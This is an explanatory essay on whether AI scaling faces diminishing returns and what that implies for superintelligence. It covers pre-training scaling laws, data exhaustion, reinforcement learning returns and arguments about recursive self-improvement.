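# Whether AI progress is hitting diminishing returns, and what that would mean for superintelligence

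## What diminishing returns means, and what it is said to show

Returns diminish when each further unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. The idea comes from economics. The usual example is a field of fixed size, where, past some point, each extra labourer adds less to the harvest than the last. In artificial intelligence (AI), the inputs are data, money, researchers' time and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The output is what the resulting system can do, by some chosen measure.

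Whether AI has reached that point has been publicly disputed since at least March 2022, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Three years later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that investors had bet roughly half a trillion dollars on the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that more data and more chips would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across the range of intellectual work. Much of the confidence in it came from a 2020 paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose researchers found that performance followed simple equations as models, datasets and compute grew.

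Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI, at which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some sceptics reason that if each improvement takes more resources and delivers less, progress will stop before AI reaches that level. This reasoning combines several claims, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

### How developers make and run a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. Such a model takes in text and uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Developers set these numbers in stages.

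The first and broadest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. At each step the training software compares the model's probabilities with the piece that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. Researchers call the prediction error the loss, and lower is better. They measure it on text kept out of the training collection, so that memorising does not help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that this loss is the basis of progress in pre-training and is easy to verify. Marcus has long objected that getting better at predicting words is different from understanding them.

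In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. RL suits verifiable tasks, whose results a grader can check easily and reliably, such as writing a program that must pass tests or producing a formal proof. Marcus argued in early 2025 that this was why developers kept showing off results on the same mathematics and coding benchmarks, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to open-ended tasks in the real world. Patel replies to objections like this by citing the history of models that reason at length before they answer. Developers first built and debugged these models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now find them useful in many other fields.

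Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece takes computation, so a user can use more inference compute by having the model reason at greater length or make many separate attempts. A developer can also run many agents at once, where an agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam treats the number of agents as another input with its own diminishing returns.

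Each of these stages has its own inputs and its own curve, so a statement that AI has hit diminishing returns is incomplete unless the speaker names the input. Marcus himself made this distinction in 2025, when he wrote that more data and compute in training no longer brought the returns they once had, but that extra reasoning time would help for a while on some kinds of problem.

### Three claims under one name

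People who speak of diminishing returns in AI may mean any of the following.

- (a) Gains per unit of compute, data or money are shrinking.
- (b) Progress per calendar year is slowing.
- (c) Progress will end short of superintelligence.

A simple calculation shows how (a) differs from (b). Suppose a model's test score rises by 10 points whenever the input grows tenfold, so that score = 10 × log₁₀(input), and developers increase the input tenfold every year.

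| Year | Input (units) | Score | Points gained in the year | Points per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.0111 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.00111 |

Between the first year and the fourth, the return on an added unit falls a thousandfold, but the score on this imaginary test still rises by the same number of points each year. This is because the yearly gain depends on how fast the input grows as well as on the curve. If the input only doubled each year, the same curve would give a steady gain of about 3 points a year. If developers instead added nine units every year, the yearly gains would be 10, 2.8, 1.7 and 1.2 points, and (b) would be true as well. Diminishing returns lead to slowing progress when nobody can pay for the next tenfold increase in input, or when the chips, electricity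 or text for it do not exist.

Computer chips are a real example. Each doubling of chip density now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues cited in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Moore's Law, the trend of regular doublings, still held for decades. Even Marcus, writing in 2022, said it had arguably begun to slow only about ten years earlier. For most of that history the industry had (a) without (b) because it hired more people.

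AI companies have done much the same with several inputs at once. Researchers often use a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Each new algorithmic gain takes more work to find than the one before. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that hiring and the growth of compute made up for this well enough to keep progress at its old pace. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas go further and find that AI progress has sped up while every unit of it has cost more in research spending. If they are right, (a) is true today and so is the opposite of (b).

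Point (a) is also ambiguous. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from model size, data or compute, and the usual ones already include diminishing returns. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, therefore reserves the phrase for results that fall below what the known formulas predict. In the table's example, a fourth tenfold increase would show diminishing returns in this sense if it brought 6 points rather than the expected 10. Marcus warned of this possibility in 2022, writing that scaling laws are observations and that nothing guarantees they will continue to hold.

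### Why a slowdown would not settle the end point

Suppose (b) were true, and the yearly gain in two imaginary fields dropped from 10 points to 5. After two years, the two fields have identical scores. In the first field, the gain keeps halving, to 2.5 and then 1.25, and the total never passes 20. In the second, the gain is 10 divided by the number of the year, so the next gains are 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The total there passes 25 in the seventh year and eventually passes any level. Even the first field would reach superintelligence if that required only 15 points.

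A slowdown is better evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, an economics blog post from an earlier lull in AI progress, argues that weaker returns to more data suggest a very general intelligence will arrive later than its enthusiasts expect. The writer asks readers not to take him for an AI sceptic.

Rapid progress now does not show that (c) is false either, though AI enthusiasts are tempted to infer that it does. Growth that eventually levels off follows an S-curve, and the first half of an S-curve looks exactly like exponential growth, as Am I Stronger Yet's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out. Progress may also be fast only in a narrow range of tasks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics,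 and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. One possible reading, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, is that superintelligence is terrifyingly close. Another is that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis may still struggle to plan a wedding.

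People also disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as "superintelligence". Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts it by 2030, by which he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says believers commonly expect systems *far* more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. A forecast could therefore come true on Patel's definition but fail on the one Williams describes.

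### Recursive self-improvement

The main reason to expect superintelligence soon, despite rising costs, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

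Using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice in the field, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes. It differs from an intelligence explosion, which is recursive self-improvement strong enough that each round of progress comes faster than the last. This requires a feedback loop "strong enough to accelerate over time" even if compute stays fixed, according to Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026).

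Diminishing returns therefore also matter in a second sense, as diminishing returns to research effort. Until recently, that effort grew about as fast as companies could hire. If AI systems do the research, it can grow as fast as the systems improve, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Even if this feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, that would not establish (c). Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, but he still expects ordinary steady progress to make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years.

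What a superintelligence could then accomplish is a separate question. *The Korea Times* piece notes that Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. The comparison is mostly relevant to how quickly very capable AI would change the world. It also applies to the loop, because AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, however clever they are.

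### The homogenisation argument

Another argument for (c) uses no premise about cost or pace. It concerns homogenisation, a fall in the variety of output across people, models or repeated answers. Its steps are as follows.

1. AI tools automate routine work, such as standard letters, summaries and ordinary code.
2. They do so by reproducing what is typical of the material they learned from.
3. As more people use the same tools, what people produce becomes more alike.
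4. Superintelligence needs what is not typical: ideas and methods that the existing stock of work does not contain.
5. Therefore the path of building and spreading such tools does not lead to superintelligence.

The second premise is appealing because pre-training does teach a model to give high probability to what usually comes next. In *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End*, the blogger Ephektikoi (2026) cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati for the similar view that language models are good at recalling and recombining what they have seen but do not reason or plan reliably. The third premise is about people, and it could hold even if the second were false, because if millions of users took the same brilliant, untypical answer from one model, their work would still converge.

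The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, where "typical" has a slightly different meaning than in the second. In the second premise, a typical output is one that is probable given the training text. In the fourth, discoveries are what count as untypical. The conclusion therefore requires a reason to think that a system trained on probable text cannot make discoveries. It also requires developers to keep building models in the way the second premise describes. Reinforcement learning already complicates that assumption, since it favours attempts that score well, whether or not they are typical.

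### Who holds what

Among the sceptics, Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". More recently, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof amazing but stresses that it took months of expert human guidance and does not mean that AGI has arrived. Yann LeCun, who shares a Turing Award for deep learning, mocked Marcus's "wall" at the time but thinks word prediction alone is a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Ephektikoi, a secondhand source who wrote with AI assistance. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects very rapid progress and doubts only that there will be an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*,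 expects superhuman engineering within a few years from models that remain much the same in nature. Williams counts the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that capabilities are growing fast but question the speed and scale of what believers expect next. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Cotra thinks that AI is already accelerating AI research dramatically and that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have said it would take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030.

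## Pre-training: what more data and computing power buy

Researchers can measure diminishing returns most exactly in pre-training, because they can fit a curve through the losses of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the OpenAI equations that raised hopes for scaling. They are power laws, in which loss falls as a power of model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so the second doubling adds twice as many parameters as the first but lowers the loss by slightly less. Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off somewhere above zero, but their equations don't include a term for that minimum.

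### The scaling law and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added that term. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, as researchers call the pieces of text that a model reads. They fitted the final loss with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

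- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. After "she put the book on the", several words could follow, and no amount of training can reveal which one the writer chose.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The last two terms together make up the reducible loss, and lowering one does not lower the other. If a developer enlarges the model without adding training text, the loss approaches E + B/D^b but never falls below it.

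Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase in compute on size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher. Some of the diminishing returns from larger models therefore came from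 training them on too little text.

The original constants contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also upholds the advice on how to divide compute. The corrected formula is:

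loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to Chinchilla and then multiplies both inputs by ten, twice.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

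Each step takes 100 times as much compute as the one before. The first lowers the loss by 0.088 and the second by 0.039. The first step cuts the total loss by only about 4 percent, but it cuts the reducible loss by 56 percent, from 0.157 to 0.069. All three rows lie beyond the range of model sizes used in the fit, the last one very far beyond it.

### Are the exponents too small?

One of the strongest recent arguments against scaling depends on which of those two percentages is used. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) notes that published exponents for language models usually lie between 0.05 and 0.10. If loss = A/N^0.1, where A is a constant and N is the amount of resources, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues report for compute, it would take about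 a million times. The paper compares this with numerical simulation in physics, where halving the error takes about 1.4 times the resources with a typical grid method and four times with random sampling, which specialists already consider poor. It concludes that this way of building AI will demand more energy than anyone can sustain.

The arithmetic is right for a curve that runs down to zero. On the corrected Hoffmann formula, however, no amount of compute or data could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of 1.974 is far below the floor of 1.8172. Even a perfect predictor of text would score only 8 percent better than Chinchilla. The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, halves each time compute grows about 49-fold. (The exponent for compute is ab/(a + b), or 0.178, and 2^(1/0.178) is about 49.) With the original unrounded constants, the factor is about 88.

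Succi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They correctly show that the floor, which they call a "pedestal", makes the effective exponent of the total loss slide towards zero as models grow. At Chinchilla's scale, 1 percent more compute lowers the total loss by only about 0.014 percent. They care about the total because a sound numerical method should approach the exact answer, with its error shrinking to zero. But even a perfect model of text would have a loss above zero, because people's choice of the next word is partly unpredictable. The proper counterpart of a simulation's error is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. That gap is the reducible loss, which does shrink to zero in the Hoffmann formula.

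Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. They draw on work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the exponent is roughly 4 divided by the number of independent dimensions along which the data vary. Succi and colleagues put that number at about 100 for language models, which would give an exponent of 0.04. The corrected exponents for size and data, about 0.35 and 0.37, would imply about 11 dimensions. Either the estimate of 100 is wrong, or the relation applies to something other than the reducible loss.

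Two parts of their worry still hold. A factor of 49 per halving is still steep, and two halvings take about 2,400 times the compute. The floor that the scaling argument needs is also an estimate, since nobody can observe a perfect predictor. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's whole reducible loss.

### From loss to ability

Neither percentage measures what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model can solve a given problem.

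An older projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how spending more on computing would improve AI's ability to write programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 percent. A billion dollars would bring it to about 80 percent and a trillion to only 90. The projection considered only computing spending, and record pass rates had already exceeded these figures when it came out because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

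For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed after all later training. As compute multiplies, this limit follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then hardly at all. At 10^24 FLOP, a little more than Chinchilla's budget, it is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

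On an S-curve, the same 100-fold increase in compute can have very different effects. A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.89 might take a model from failing a test to passing it on the steep part of the curve, but might change nothing on the flat parts. Early on the curve, each further tenfold increase in compute raises test scores by more than the last, even though it reduces loss by less.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the limits move over time. They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, over four periods that ended in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the old curve still fitted the newer models well. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it at the same pre-training compute. Training after the pre-training stage seems to explain the difference. Models fresh from pre-training score close to the limit on tests of knowledge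 but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. More pre-training still appears to be the main way to increase a model's knowledge, at least among the openly available models in these data.

Some tasks may not improve with scale at all. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 percent at every size, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Over the same range, accuracy in simple arithmetic rose from 2.4 to 31 percent.

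A flat line near the level of guessing could also be the bottom of an S-curve, rather than the ceiling in the paper's title. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored far above guessing on MMLU as a whole. The measurements are also unreliable. Marín used only 250 questions per task, and in a second experiment two of the same models, before any alteration, scored 44 and 50 percent on MMLU. He ran the tests in January 2024 and leaves open whether the result applies to newer designs. The experiment does support the narrower warning that a developer who watches only the loss may not notice that some ability has stopped improving.

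### How much text is left

Under the scaling law, the amount of training text must grow along with model size, and reaching the last row of the table would take 140 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast they have since updated. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that only 10 to 40 percent of this text was good enough to train on, then scaled the result up because developers can use the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

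The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. The date would come about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the scaling law, as many do to make the finished model cheaper to run.

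Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If the corrected formula held that far, which is a big assumption, the reducible loss would be about 0.02, or an eighth of Chinchilla's. By these numbers, the text runs out only after scaling has removed most of the loss it can remove. How reassuring that is depends on whether the last eighth consists of trivia or of the hardest reasoning in the text.

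Repeating text is the obvious remedy, but Villalobos and colleagues already counted it in their 400 trillion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that up to about four epochs, or passes through the training set, are nearly as good as fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this more closely by comparing models trained repeatedly on the same text with models of the same size trained only on new text. They define a repeated token's value as the amount of fresh text that would have given the same improvement, divided by the amount of repeated text. A token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value then falls, reaching one half after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten epochs at 300.

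In one of Chai and Xiong's tests, a model with a billion parameters was trained on the same billion tokens four times. Each repeated token was worth an average of 0.59 new ones, so the model did about as well as if it had been trained on 2.8 billion different tokens. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They conclude that a fixed stock of text limits both the useful size of a model and the useful number of passes, and that extra compute beyond those limits makes the loss worse.

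How developers repeat the text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that spreading the repeats over the whole run does much less harm than replaying one portion several times in a row. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) covers duplicates that slip into otherwise fresh text. When duplicates made up a tenth of all tokens, the worst pattern of repetition wasted about a third of the compute in the largest models tested. A moderately large set of documents repeated many times did more damage than a tiny set repeated even more often.

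The limit Chai and Xiong describe depends partly on the training method, which they did not vary. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with little text and unlimited compute. With the usual method, they hit the same limit: on 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, a setting that stops a model from fitting its training text too closely, to about 30 times its usual value. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. They also trained a single model, an eighth of the size of the averaged models together, that kept 83 percent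 of the benefit of averaging.

Their 200 million tokens are a tiny amount next to the 10 trillion or more in a large training run, and their claim that the gain will persist is an extrapolation. Even if it does persist, a one-time improvement by a factor of 5.17 would postpone the shortage by only a little less than two years, because datasets are growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks would add about a year and a half, but they point out that using this data would raise legal problems and gravely violate users' privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

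Text written by models, called synthetic data, has no such limit on quantity. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text. At large data budgets, mixing one third web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer prose or as questions and answers with two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training only on textbooks invented by a model was clearly worse. Rewriting with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters brought no reliable gain.

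These results suggest that synthetic data can usefully supplement other training data but is a poor replacement for it. The tests stopped at 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and the benefit seemed weaker for larger models. Models that learn mainly from other models' output can also degrade, as the later discussion of sameness explains. Villalobos and colleagues see the most promise for synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check answers before models train on them. They expect such methods, together with more efficient learning, to overcome the shortage of public text. That seems reasonable, but their argument for it is mostly qualitative.

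### What became of the wall

In March 2022, Marcus claimed that deep learning was "hitting a wall". As a prediction about the next few years, this was wrong. That same month, Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to get a better model from the same compute. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which most observers thought was far better than GPT-3.

The claim returned with better evidence in November 2024. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding. OpenAI staff and other researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and said synthetic data was making the new model resemble the old ones. Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the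 results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He said the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Sutskever had left OpenAI to start a company with much less money than its rivals, so he had something to gain if ideas mattered more than scale, but his remark still carried weight because it went against the position he was known for.

A smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion does not show that the scaling law failed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Outside estimates that Villalobos and colleagues cite put GPT-4 at around 5 × 10^25, about 160 times as much. On the corrected formula, that increase removes about 60 percent of the reducible loss, and a further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula predicts a smaller improvement than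 the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Gwern would speak of diminishing returns only if Orion had fallen short of that prediction. The press reports described staff impressions and test results, which cannot show whether it did without figures for loss and compute.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. GPT-5 followed in August and became the company's main model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its improvements probably did not come from a larger pre-training run. This fits the distinction Marcus drew in 2025 between training and longer reasoning. It is also what one would expect if the scaling law had held all along. When removing the next third of the reducible loss costs ten times as much as everything before it, a company has good reason to spend on other kinds of training that are still early and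 cheap.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether pre-training has regained importance in the frontier models of 2026, because companies that sell access to closed models usually do not disclose how many parameters, training tokens or how much compute they used. This secrecy began before 2026. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their record of dataset sizes, and could only infer from the estimated compute that each had used something like 13 trillion tokens. For closed models, Zhang and colleagues relied on public lists that outsiders compile.

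Researchers can see more of how open models are trained than closed ones, and they say pre-training increasingly repeats the same text. Chai and Xiong start from that observation, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* goes further, calling pre-training "now data-constrained". Neither source gives figures for a leading closed model. Nobody outside the companies that make those models can tell how much of the latest gains came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

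## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and many agents

Published experiments show how returns diminish for RL, longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents. These methods depend on one another, because RL trains a model to use long reasoning well.

### The reinforcement learning curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. The software compared each attempt's score with the average for that problem, then made the tokens in above-average attempts slightly more probable and those in below-average attempts slightly less probable.

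If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from it, because no attempt beats the average. When each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 contain both a success and a failure. At 50 percent nearly all of them do, and at 99 percent the share falls back to about 15 percent. RL should therefore start slowly, speed up as the model begins to solve more problems, and slow down again as it masters them.

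Khatri and colleagues found a curve of this shape. Their experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of successful attempts on 1,000 problems that the model had not trained on, and fitted this formula:

success rate = R + (A – R)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute and R is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of tests, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the training method that Khatri and colleagues recommend. If B is 2, the model reaches 80 percent of the possible gain at twice M and 99 percent at ten times M, after which more training on the same problems adds almost nothing to that model's success rate.

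Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But each ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training method. With an earlier version of the method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the small one using a sixth of the RL compute. Developers who reach the flat part of one curve can therefore move to a higher one, although a larger model also costs more to pre-train.

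Early results may not always reveal where performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line to two training runs, plotting performance against the logarithm of compute, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the original range. In the extended runs, the one trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the one that also included programming levelled off. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

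### How much RL each gain takes

In late 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated the returns for commercial models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose with compute. The score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times as much RL compute.

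The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. The rounded scores above imply a figure closer to 4,000, but a later chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. The difference in slope also means that ten times as much RL compute raises scores about as much as three times as much inference compute. This matches another OpenAI chart, in which o3, with about ten times the RL compute of o1, reached the same scores with a third of the tokens.

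Scaling up RL added little to total training compute in 2025 only because developers had started with so little of it. Suppose RL adds 1 percent to the compute used in pre-training. Ten times as much RL then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of about 9 percent. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that scaling RL while it still added little to the total might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5.

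Ord also estimated how much RL compute it would take to match each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Two earlier estimates, one of them based on board games, equate such a step with about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord converts that to a million times as much RL compute, a figure he calls an educated guess. To scale up a model like Grok 4 by that much, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and training would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

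The cost arithmetic is sound, but the slope comes from one company's charts, and the training curves cover only one kind of mathematics test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The exchange rate also treats RL and inference compute as substitutes, but Ord himself compares two Claude models and finds that RL let the newer one use about 30 times as many tokens productively, which accounted for most of its improvement. A company that had bought more inference instead of doing RL would not have got the same result.

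Ord's line is also far shallower than the S-curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. With B = 2, a fourfold increase in compute takes a model from 20 to 80 percent of its possible gain. A likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems. OpenAI has not published its methods, but it may have added harder problems and improved its training as compute grew. The long, shallow line could then consist of many short, steep curves. If so, further gains from RL depend on new problems that software can grade, and a shortage of those could end the trend before a shortage of chips does.

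### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Some researchers doubt that RL extends a model's abilities at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before RL, known as base models, with the same models after RL. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better at one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

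Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. For each model, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems it had solved from a school mathematics dataset and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of its 25. In programming, a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

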